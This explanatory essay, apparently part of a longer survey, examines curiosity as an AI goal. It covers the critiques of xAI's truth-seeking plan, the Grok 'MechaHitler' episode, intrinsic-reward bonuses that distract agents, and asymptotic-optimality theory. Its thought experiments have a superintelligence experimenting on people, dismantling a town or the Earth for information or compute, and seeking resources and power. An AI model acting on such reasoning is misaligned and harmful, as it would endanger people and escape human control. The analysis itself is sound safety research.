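When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building an AI that is "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He argued that it would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, and added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to follow a moral rule could end up doing the opposite.

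The argument needs several premises:

- Developers can give a superintelligence the goal of understanding the universe.
- The AI can learn more from people than from anything else it could do with the same matter and energy.
- It learns most about people by leaving them alive, free and well.
- People stay this informative indefinitely.

The writer Scott Alexander disputed all four premises in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. He argued that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and study the rest in simulation. The premise about good treatment is the weakest of the four, because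 the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer an observation to a harmful experiment that yields the same information.

The comparison with Mars shows at most that an inhabited planet is more interesting than a barren one. This doesn't establish the premise about matter and energy, because a superintelligence could compare people with anything it could build in their place. Alexander suggests intelligent lizard-people or an enormous particle accelerator made from the Earth's atoms.

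Suppose observing a town yields 10 bits on the first day and half the previous day's amount on each day after that. The agent could instead dismantle the town and build a detector that yields 1 bit a day. Over 30 days, watching the town throughout yields just under 20 bits, while watching for four days and then building the detector yields 18.75 + 26 = 44.75 bits. The agent therefore destroys the town on the fifth day, when the detector would yield more, even though the town yielded far more at first.

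### What a defender could reply

A defender could reply that people, unlike the town in this example with its fixed stock of facts, invent things, change their cultures and create new problems, so an observer might never finish learning about them. Destroying them would also destroy knowledge that the agent could never recover. The formal agent takes such losses into account, as its caution about the sealed room showed.

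This is a good reason for the agent not to destroy people hastily, but a weaker reason to keep them indefinitely. Once a Kullback-Leibler agent has a good model of how people behave, the remaining randomness in their choices is worth nothing to it. A Shannon agent would value that randomness, but it could get more from a random number generator. The reply works only if people keep producing new patterns that the agent can learn and can't get more easily elsewhere. Even then, the agent might prefer to keep people in captivity, or to keep only a sample of them.

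Alexander shares Musk's affection for curiosity and finds it creepy to program one culture's morality into an AI. He thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for making the AI safe. But he would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop. He sees little evidence for Musk's worry that an AI's values could flip, and notes that curiosity could flip in the same way.

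Some of Alexander's examples don't apply to a properly defined knowledge seeker. He imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, so it empties the solar system to be certain. That agent resembles the prediction seeker. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent aiming to predict every possible future might jump into a trap where nothing ever changes, but that a knowledge seeker would place no value on doing so. A knowledge seeker is rewarded for evidence about which world it is in, and an empty solar system provides very little.

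This correction doesn't undermine Alexander's broader point, because he doubts that developers could install the right definition. Suppose they reward an AI for exploring ruined cities and distant moons. An AI trained this way could acquire any of many goals, including some that would be disastrous in a more powerful system, and the developers can't tell which one it has acquired. He adds that this problem is no worse for xAI than for any other company.

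### What happened at xAI

xAI's stated mission still included understanding the universe and speeding up scientific discovery. Even a modest version of "truth-seeking" has proved hard to achieve in its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, discuss the episode in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that Musk called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated" and complained that adjusting its instructions didn't fix the deeper problems. He then proposed training new versions on cleaned-up data. xAI also had to instruct Grok not to look up what Musk, the company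 or Grok itself had said on controversial topics.

Yudkowsky and Soares take this as confirmation that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode is only modest evidence against the premise that developers can install the goal they want, because a written instruction to a chatbot is a much weaker tool than training. A chatbot could also give accurate answers without wanting to find anything out, so "truth-seeking" in this sense may not involve curiosity. The episode has no bearing on whether a curious superintelligence would spare people. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Alexander. They expect a superintelligence that valued truth above everything else to be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

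### When little is left to learn

If a knowledge seeker has learned everything it can, all its actions have the same value to it, so its rule for breaking ties determines what it does. Aslanides's gridworld agent moved at random, while an agent that follows Ring and Orseau's definition picks the first of the tied actions in a fixed order. Either agent might leave people alone, but only by accident. Neither would have a reason to repair damage it had done, or even to stop an experiment still running.

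In a rich world, an agent is unlikely to run out of things to learn. More often the expected gains keep shrinking without reaching zero, and how the agent responds depends on whether it wants anything besides knowledge. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* (If Anyone Builds It) describes a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once the expected improvement became infinitesimal, it would stop exploring and turn the remaining galaxies into its favourite cheesecake. This agent values information only for the better cheesecake it might bring, so at some point more information isn't worth the resources needed to get it.

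A pure knowledge seeker has no other goal, so it will accept any loss for a thousandth of a bit of information, provided that the loss doesn't reduce what it can learn elsewhere. The same essay suggests that an AI with a curiosity drive among its other goals might replace the drive with a calculation of what information is worth. A pure knowledge seeker wouldn't make that change, because it would expect to learn less afterwards.

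Orseau expected the 2013 agent to spread its attention more widely than its predecessor. He told Muehlhauser that it probably wouldn't stay with one source of information for too long and might explore elsewhere before coming back, which he described as not being a "monomaniac agent". If he is right, people would probably be one of many subjects it studied. That might spare them some experiments, but it would not protect the materials they live on.

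### Resources for experiments

An agent may have little to learn and still have unlimited use for resources. Suppose it wants to know one hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each sensor reading is right 90% of the time. The first reading yields 0.53 bits on average, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. The total never reaches one bit, so another reading always has some value. If the agent discounts the future, it also has a reason to build many sensors and take the readings simultaneously.

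Computing power can be useful in the same way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing resources to maximize its chance of proving a conjecture. More time, security or computation always raises that chance slightly. The ideal agents of the theory wouldn't need more computation because theirs is already unlimited, but any agent that someone actually built would.

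These examples fit the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. The sensor example shows only that more readings are always worth something to the agent, not that seizing the planet is its best way to get them. A failed attempt could end its learning, and cooperating with human scientists might teach it more for a long time.

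The case for danger is therefore strongest for an agent so powerful that it risks little by taking what it wants and gains little from cooperation. For a weaker agent, restraint could be the best way to keep learning, but that restraint would depend on its circumstances and could disappear as the agent grew more powerful.

Researchers are also looking for much milder tendencies in existing systems. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats curiosity as a possible contributor to loss of control, alongside self-preservation and power-seeking. It defines curiosity as exploring or seeking information beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. One of its tests gives a language model multiple-choice questions in which exploring unknown content reduces safety.

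## Adding a learning bonus to a task reward

Most designers want an agent to do a task, and care about its learning only because learning helps with the task. They usually keep the task reward and add a learning bonus, so that at each step the agent receives

r = e + β × i,

where e is the extrinsic reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β is the bonus weight. This works with almost any learning algorithm. But the policy that earns the most combined reward may not be the one that earns the most extrinsic reward.

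### When the bonus changes the best policy

Suppose an agent can choose between two machines. The first gives a task reward of 1 per step. The second gives only 0.4, but it has a flickering display that earns the agent an intrinsic reward of 1 per step, however long it watches. If the intrinsic reward is weighted by β, the combined reward per step is 1 at the first machine and 0.4 + β at the second. When β is above 0.6, the agent's best policy is to stay at the second machine forever, which loses 0.6 of task reward per step, or 600 over 1,000 steps.

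A fading bonus limits the loss. Suppose β is 3 and the display's intrinsic reward is 1/√n on the agent's nth step there. The weighted bonus is above 0.6 for the first 24 steps, so the agent stays at the display for those steps and gives up 14.4 of task reward. It spends the rest of the run at the first machine.

There is a general limit on the loss. Let E(π) be the expected total extrinsic reward of a policy π, and I(π) its expected total intrinsic reward. If policy m is best for the combined reward and policy t is best for the task, then E(m) + βI(m) is at least E(t) + βI(t). Rearranging gives

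E(t) − E(m) ≤ β × [ I(m) − I(t) ].

The agent's task loss is therefore at most β times the extra intrinsic reward it collects. If the intrinsic reward is information gain and the agent updates exactly, the expected total intrinsic reward cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. A reward for prediction error has no such limit. In the two-arm problem, a bonus of β per bit of information gained can reduce the expected task reward by at most 0.88β, however many pulls there are.

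The inequality assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the combined reward. An agent in training can lose more, because pursuing the bonus may keep it from discovering where the task reward is.

### Mixed results on Atari

For years, researchers tested learning bonuses mainly on Atari video games. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested a prediction-based bonus on 14 games and found that it lowered the score on Q\*bert. The game's environment changes dramatically, and the predictor could not adapt quickly. As a result, almost every state earned nearly the same bonus, so the bonus could not guide the agent's exploration.

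Later papers often reported record scores on the sparse-reward game Montezuma's Revenge, but they used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several bonuses using the same algorithm and 200 million frames of play. They tuned each method on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran it on other games. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, which has no bonus and takes a random action some of the time.

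The baseline did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. An older bonus based on estimated visit counts reached about 5,000, matching more recent bonuses. On five of the six games known for hard exploration, however, the bonuses did about as well as the baseline, and on Gravitar the baseline was clearly ahead. In the easier games, the count bonus lowered the score in all but one game, and two bonuses based on prediction error only matched the baseline. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms, rather than better bonuses, may explain much of the earlier progress.

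*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) isolates the problem in a small map. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a spot near the top. Red dots appear along a corridor at the bottom, in new random positions each episode, so they stay novel. The bonus was the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, a method called random network distillation (RND). Over five runs, agents with this bonus were distracted by the dots and earned less than agents trained on the task reward alone.

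The team then compared the two approaches on 61 Atari games. A run with the bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring a run without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. The bonus therefore gave no overall advantage, although it helped greatly in some games and hurt in others. Tuning β for each game did not solve the problem. Making the two rewards about equal in size greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge.

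### The same choice in language-model agents

Language-model agents face a similar problem, because training often rewards only the final answer. An agent that searches for documents before answering learns little about which searches helped. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes intrinsic motivation among the methods for making language models explore during training.

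Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, trained an agent, InfoReasoner, to answer questions using retrieved documents. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus β times the average bonus per search. Because the bonus is averaged, the agent can't increase it just by searching more often.

To calculate the bonus, the system samples answers from the model with and without the retrieved document. It groups answers that mean the same thing and estimates the probability of the correct group in each case. The bonus is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the bonus is ln 4, or about 1.39.

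InfoReasoner's bonus differs from information gain, which would also reward the model for becoming confidently wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and a misleading document lowers the correct one's probability from 0.5 to 0.01. The entropy of the model's beliefs falls by 0.92 bits, but the bonus is −3.9. The designers can calculate this bonus only because they know the correct answers to the training questions.

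They trained a model with three billion parameters at six bonus weights and measured its average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Bonus weight β | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.9 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 32.0 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that information should contribute substantially to the reward without dominating it. Every positive weight beat a weight of zero, but the scores go up and down as the weight increases instead of rising to a peak and then falling, which suggests that chance explains some of the differences. The results are stronger evidence for using some bonus than for 0.6 being the best weight.

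A bonus for each search can also undervalue the first step of a longer inquiry. One test question asks where the band that made the album *Love Bites* formed. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another lists Bolton as the place where Buzzcocks formed. The two documents together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, so an agent that receives a separate bonus for each document gets too little credit for finding both.

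Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that writes mathematical proofs and can look things up in a textbook that doesn't contain the solutions. An incorrect proof scores −1. A correct proof scores 1, plus a bonus β if the agent successfully used the textbook at least once. The bonus falls from 1 to 0.25 over 50 training steps.

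They also tried "tool credit", in which a frozen copy of the original model judges whether each use of the book was productive. Training gives less credit to unproductive uses.

| Training | Correct proofs (%) | Attempts using the book (%) | Uses per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 36.9 | 1.5 |
| Correctness only | 74.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Correctness and tool credit | 76.2 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| Correctness and bonus | 77.0 | 79.9 | 5.9 |
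| Correctness, bonus and tool credit | 79.5 | 58.4 | 3.0 |

An agent trained on correctness alone almost stopped using its textbook, even though the book helped. The fully trained agent proved 79.5% of the exercises with the book and 71.7% without it. The bonus kept the agent reading long enough to learn how to benefit from the book. But with the bonus alone, the agent used the book almost six times per attempt. Adding tool credit halved that number and raised accuracy.

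Because the bonus depends on success, an incorrect proof can never score more than a correct one. But the agent can still raise its expected score by using the book when doing so makes it less accurate. If it is right with probability p using the book and q without it, its expected scores are (2 + β)p − 1 and 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, using the book scores higher when p is above 0.6 for β = 1, and when p is above 0.8 even after β has fallen to 0.25. The bonus did no harm in the experiment because the trained agent was more accurate with the book, but it could have done harm if the book had been unhelpful.

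### Constraining the agent to do its task

Chen and colleagues propose using the bonus only to choose among policies that are equally good at the task. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from the problem

maximise E(π) + βI(π), subject to E(π) = max E,

where max E is the most extrinsic reward that any policy can earn. A solution to this problem loses no task reward, whatever the value of β.

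The agent doesn't know max E, so EIPO trains two policies, one on the combined reward and one on the task reward alone. The task policy provides a running estimate of what is achievable. A multiplier α, which is never negative, penalises the mixed policy for falling short of it. The mixed policy then maximises

(1 + α) E(π) + βI(π),

so its effective bonus weight is β / (1 + α). Training alternates between the two policies, and after each round of improving the mixed policy it updates the multiplier:

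α ← α − step size × [ E(mixed policy) − E(task policy) ].

α rises when the mixed policy does worse at the task, which makes the bonus count for less, and falls when the policy does better. In the example with two machines and a permanent bonus, β is 3, so the effective weight drops below 0.6 once α passes 4, which makes the agent leave the display.

On the map with the red dots, α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, held steady as the agent began to find the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. The EIPO agent earned more than agents trained with the ordinary bonus or with no bonus. On the 61 Atari games, an EIPO run had a 0.65 probability of outscoring a run trained on the task reward alone.

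EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. A schedule can't suit every game, and in Carnival, α fell late in training, just as the score jumped. In the games where the ordinary bonus had already helped, EIPO's average was slightly higher, but the confidence intervals were so wide that the two may be equally good.

The practical method has weaker guarantees than the problem it is derived from. It can't detect that the mixed policy is falling short if the task policy has also failed to find a better strategy. EIPO also uses each policy's experience to estimate the other's performance, which works only if the two behave similarly. The gains were less consistent with a different bonus. The constraint applies to the final policy, so it doesn't limit how much reward the agent gives up during training.

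### Bonuses that cancel out

Lidayan and colleagues instead change the form of the bonus, using the Bayes-adaptive process, in which the agent's position includes everything it has learned. They divide the value of a position into the value of the information the agent has gathered and the value of opportunity, which is what the agent could expect from its physical state if it still had only its initial beliefs. For example, a position next to a known goal has a high value of opportunity.

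A bonus helps if it tracks a part of this value that the learning algorithm underestimates. A novelty bonus roughly measures the value of information, and a bonus for approaching a goal roughly measures the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when the measure is poor. For example, a bonus based on prediction error rewards the agent for watching a television showing random noise.

To limit the harm from a poor measure, they use potential-based shaping, a technique dating from 1999. The designer chooses a function φ, the potential, that says how desirable a position is, and rewards changes in it. Here the potential can depend on the whole history h:

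bonus = γφ(h after the step) − φ(h before the step),

where γ is the discount factor. When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential is bounded and the run never ends, the total is −φ(h₀), where h₀ is the starting history. Every policy gets this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

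If a run stops after k steps, the term γᵏφ(h_k) remains, and it can differ between policies. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the best policy for the shaped reward falls short of the best policy over those k steps by at most 2γᵏ times the largest absolute value of the potential φ. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, the shortfall is at most about 1.3% of the potential's largest absolute value.

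The leftover term explains why a fixed bonus per bit distorted the two-arm problem. On average, such a bonus is a change in potential, with φ equal to −β times the entropy of the agent's beliefs. But the run is short and has no discounting, so an agent that finishes with more knowledge keeps a larger total bonus. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the run removes this difference. An agent with two pulls left then receives a total bonus of 0.88β whether or not it tries the unknown arm, so it again compares 0.95 with 1.0 and chooses the safe arm.

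Conversely, they prove that any bonus without the potential-based form changes the optimal behaviour in at least one environment.

These results concern an agent that plans over its whole lifetime of learning. Most algorithms instead learn a policy for repeated episodes, and the leftover term can still favour one policy within an episode. Lidayan and colleagues show that the harm eventually becomes negligible if the potential is bounded and never falls during training. Such a potential must level off, so the advantage it can give to any policy shrinks towards zero. They don't show how long this takes.

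They illustrate the theorem with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 per pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has tried all 100 receives a bonus of −10 whichever lever it pulls next, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. In the experiment, the bonus made the agent try more levers without preventing it from settling on the correct one.

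A second agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, and it kept switching between the correct lever and others because switching earned more. Always pulling the correct lever earns 10 per pull and no bonus. Cycling through ten levers, including the correct one, earns an average of only 1 per pull but adds a bonus of 23, if the entropy uses natural logarithms.

### Three bonuses for Mountain Car

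Lidayan and colleagues also tested their approach on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem from the LPM tests. The car starts in a valley and gets a reward of -1 per step until it reaches a flag up the slope or 200 steps have passed. They compared three ways of rewarding the car's horizontal distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each.

Adding the distance directly to the reward made the car travel further early in training, but the car then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would end the episode and the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn, perhaps because it received a negative bonus whenever it rolled back down.

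The third version's potential was the greatest distance reached so far in training, slightly smoothed. It can't fall, and the width of the track limits it. The car explored further and learned to reach the flag sooner, and it didn't learn to avoid it.

The test shows that a bonus can speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns to do. But preserving the best policy does not guarantee faster learning, since the second version preserved it and did not help. The designers still had to know that distance from the bottom of the valley was worth exploring.

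They converted a curiosity bonus in a similar way. Their test environment was a corridor of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. An agent with a large enough bonus for prediction error learned to watch the television. They replaced the bonus with two potentials, one based on a fixed measure of each state's novelty and the other on the best accuracy the agent's model had reached on a fixed set of transitions. With these potentials, the agent found the reward sooner than it did without a bonus and did not get stuck.

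### Corrections that depend on the action

Bonuses based on potentials are safe in every environment because their future total doesn't depend on what the agent does next. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, point out that this condition is stricter than necessary, since a bonus can favour some actions over others as long as the best actions for the task remain the best overall. Their method, ADOPS, starts with any bonus and changes it only where it would stop the task's best actions from being the best overall.

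The method requires separate estimates of future extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Let V_E and V_I be the agent's expected extrinsic and intrinsic totals under its current policy. For a particular action, let Q_E be the expected extrinsic total, F the immediate bonus, and N the expected later bonuses after discounting. ADOPS adds a correction C to the bonus:

- If Q_E < V_E, then C = min(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − N − F − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number.
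- Otherwise, C = max(0, V_E + V_I − Q_E − N − F).

Suppose V_E is 10 and V_I is 2, so the current policy has a total value of 12. A distracting action has a Q_E of 9, an immediate bonus of 4 and later bonuses worth 1, for a total of 14. It is worse than average for the task but looks better overall, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by just over 2, leaving its total just below 12. If the immediate bonus were 1, the action's total would be 11 and ADOPS would not change the bonus. If an action had a Q_E of 11 and no bonuses, ADOPS would add a bonus of 1 to bring its total to 12.

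Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, using RND as the original bonus. None of the earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy outperformed the uncorrected bonus. One of them reduced the bonus to zero halfway through training. It did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. Removing the bonus can therefore reduce reward more than keeping it does if the agent still needs the bonus to explore.

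All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs each. The clearest improvement came from the version that phases in the correction gradually (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence from a single game. The method also relies on the agent's estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training, when the agent most needs to explore.

### Weighing regret against information

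Information-directed sampling avoids a fixed bonus weight altogether. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, developed it for problems such as bandits, where an action doesn't change what the agent can do later. At each step, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise

Δ² / g.

Here Δ is the expected regret, the gap between the reward the agent expects on this step and the reward it would expect if it knew the best action. The denominator g is the expected information gain about which action is best. Facts that don't help identify the best action don't increase g.

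In the two-arm problem, an agent that knew which arm was better would average 0.65 per pull. The safe arm therefore has an expected regret of 0.15 and reveals nothing, while the unknown arm has an expected regret of 0.35 and reveals 0.88 bits. The agent can mix the two:

| Probability of the unknown arm | Expected regret | Bits | Squared regret per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.182 |
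| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.142 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.136 |
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.139 |

The ratio is lowest at 0.75, so the agent tries the unknown arm three times in four. It behaves as if it were using a bonus weight of Δ/(2g), recalculated at every step. The bonus equals half the current expected regret, and it disappears once the agent knows which action is best.

Squaring the regret in the ratio makes it possible to bound the total regret. If the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, the regret on each step is at most √(Γg), where g is the information gained on that step. The information gains can't add up to more than H, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. The total expected regret over T steps is therefore at most √(ΓHT). This limit grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step falls towards zero.

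The agent will also take an action it knows is not the best if that action reveals enough. Suppose exactly one of four arms pays 1 on every pull, and a help desk pays nothing but names the winning arm. Pulling an arm at random has an expected regret of 0.75 and yields 0.81 bits, so the ratio of squared regret to information is 0.69. Asking the desk has a regret of 1 and yields 2 bits, for a ratio of 0.5, and no mixture of the two has a lower ratio. The agent therefore asks once and then always pulls the winning arm. Thompson sampling never asks, because the desk can't be the best action, and it makes 1.5 losing pulls on average before it finds the winning arm.

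Russo and Van Roy found that their method outperformed Thompson sampling in simulations of several standard bandit problems. But it ignores how many steps remain. With one pull left in the two-arm problem, it still picks the unknown arm with probability 0.75, so its expected reward is 0.35, while the safe arm would give 0.5. They designed the method for long runs, where such losses at the end matter little. The ratio can also be difficult to calculate in large problems.

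### Objectives that already contain an information term

A designer who adds a bonus has to decide what to measure and how much weight to give it. Some objectives already include an information term. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, explain which ones do by describing the agent's goal as a desired probability distribution over observations.

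An agent with an evidence objective tries to make its observations as probable as possible under the desired distribution, while an agent with a divergence objective tries to make the distribution of its observations match the desired one. Suppose the desired distribution gives red a probability of 0.7 and blue 0.3, and the agent can choose the colour it sees. It always chooses red under an evidence objective, but only 70% of the time under a divergence objective.

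The divergence objective equals the evidence objective plus the entropy of the predicted observations, so it favours varied futures. It also splits into two terms. The divergence of the agent's mixed prediction from the desired distribution is

(average divergence of each world's prediction from the desired distribution) − (expected information gain).

Minimising the whole objective therefore favours information gain, other things being equal. An evidence objective has no information-gain term. Millidge, Seth and Buckley find that most objectives in reinforcement learning derive from evidence objectives, so designers have to add an exploration bonus separately. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), a thesis, uses the same distinction to explain why different approaches explore differently.

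An information term in the formula doesn't guarantee that the agent prefers information to noise, because the other term can cancel it. Suppose the desired distribution is an even split between 0 and 1, and the agent has the two buttons from earlier, where A shows a coin flip and B always shows the same unknown digit. Pressing B yields 1 bit of information, but whichever digit B shows, its predicted distribution given that digit diverges from the even split by 1 bit. Both terms are zero for A, so the totals are equal and the agent is indifferent between the buttons for a single press, as the Shannon agent was.

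The derivation doesn't determine how much information should count, either. A designer can express a task reward in this form by making each observation's desired probability proportional to exp(reward). The divergence objective is then equivalent to maximising expected reward plus the entropy of the observations. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the entropy counts for a tenth as much relative to the task. The scale of the rewards therefore sets the trade-off, as β does, and the designer still has to choose it.

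## Exploring where damage cannot be undone

An agent that lingers at a distracting display loses some reward but can still return to its task. Other exploratory actions can't be undone. For example, a robot that drives off a quay to see what happens can't learn anything more afterward. This matters for the theory of exploration because the strongest long-run guarantees require an agent to keep exploring forever.

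### Optimal in the long run

No agent can act well from its first step in a world it knows nothing about, so Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked only how it performs eventually. Let V\*(h) be the most discounted reward that any policy could expect after history h, and V(h) what the agent's own policy can expect, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is

- strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V\*(h) − V(h) goes to zero as the history grows;
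- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

Either must hold with probability 1 in every computable world, meaning every world whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. The 2011 paper covered only worlds without randomness. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. For example, mistakes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are allowed, since only 20 of them fall in the first million steps.

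AIXI meets neither standard, because it can stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) includes a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops below 1%. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so a Bayes-optimal agent never tries it again, even if the rewards would have started at step 101.

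A fixed schedule of random exploration doesn't fix this. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, but something important is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it will on average explore at only one of those steps in its whole life.

However, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually avoid long stretches of "down". But in another computable world, a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that never completes the stretch receives the same rewards in both worlds and fails to meet the standard in the second. A random policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring approaches zero.

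### Exploring in proportion to what is left to learn

An agent can use expected information gain to decide when to explore. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, combined a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one, and later work refined this into an agent called BayesExp, which normally maximises expected reward. As Aslanides and colleagues describe it, whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, the agent acts as a knowledge seeker for one effective horizon, the time after which discounting makes rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, and counting less than 1% of the total weight as negligible, that is 459 steps. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent eventually explores even when it expects to learn little. If its prior has finite entropy, these bursts of exploration become rarer, and this makes BayesExp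 weakly optimal.

Bursts of this length are an obstacle to strong optimality, because the agent's expected reward can drop sharply each time one starts. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter avoided the problem in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers expeditions of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan for m steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step Inq can begin an expedition or take the next action of one that would have begun k steps ago. The probability of each choice is

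min [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × G(m, k) ],

where G(m, k) is the gain expected from the expedition when it began and η is a constant. Otherwise Inq maximises expected reward. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, because there are m possible values of k for each length m, and 1/(m(m + 1)) summed over all lengths is exactly 1.

Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition. It has to choose a two-step expedition twice, with a probability of at most 1/12 each time, so the probability of completing one this way is at most 1/144. This keeps a long expedition from ruining the agent's expected reward, though it seems wasteful.

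The proof that Inq is strongly optimal goes as follows:

1. Suppose the probability of starting an m-step expedition exceeded some positive ε infinitely often. Each time, Inq would complete the expedition with probability at least εᵐ, and would expect to gain at least ε/η from it. The total would be infinite, but it cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. The probability must therefore fall to zero.
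2. The probability depends on the expected gain, so that falls to zero too. Since an expedition is the most informative plan of its length, no other plan of that length has much left to teach.
3. With probability 1, the agent's belief in the true world stays above some positive level. If the agent's predictions for a plan still differed from the truth, the plan would therefore be informative. So the predictions become accurate for every plan.
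4. The agent can now pick a nearly optimal plan, and it almost never departs from it to explore.

The last step needs a bounded horizon, meaning the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted with age. Cohen and his co-authors suspect that strong optimality is impossible without one. Lattimore and Hutter had already found a discount function with a growing horizon for which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Inq must also be uncomputable, because for any computable deterministic policy there is a computable world that pays 1 for every action except the one the policy picks. A similar construction works against random policies. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) lists as an open question exactly how far Inq is from being computable.

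An approximation of Inq can run in small worlds. In tests on mazes like Aslanides's, each with a single random dispenser, it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, it again matched BayesExp but beat Thompson sampling, probably because the agents planned only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling drew a world with a dispenser more than six steps away, it moved at random, while the other two still had a reason to visit new tiles. The results support exploring for information, but they show no practical advantage of strong over weak optimality, and the mazes contained nothing dangerous.

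### The argument for destruction

Cohen and colleagues then asked what happens to such agents in a dangerous world. Their one assumption about the true world, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action leads to a value approaching 1, meaning nearly maximal reward forever.

They also define an event as remaining reachable if a recognisable situation recurs without end and a fixed plan would bring about the event from there with at least some probability ε. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or stops being reachable.

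Consider a robot that crosses a bridge every day, and the plan of leaning far out over the rail.

1. Suppose the robot carries out the plan only three times in its life.
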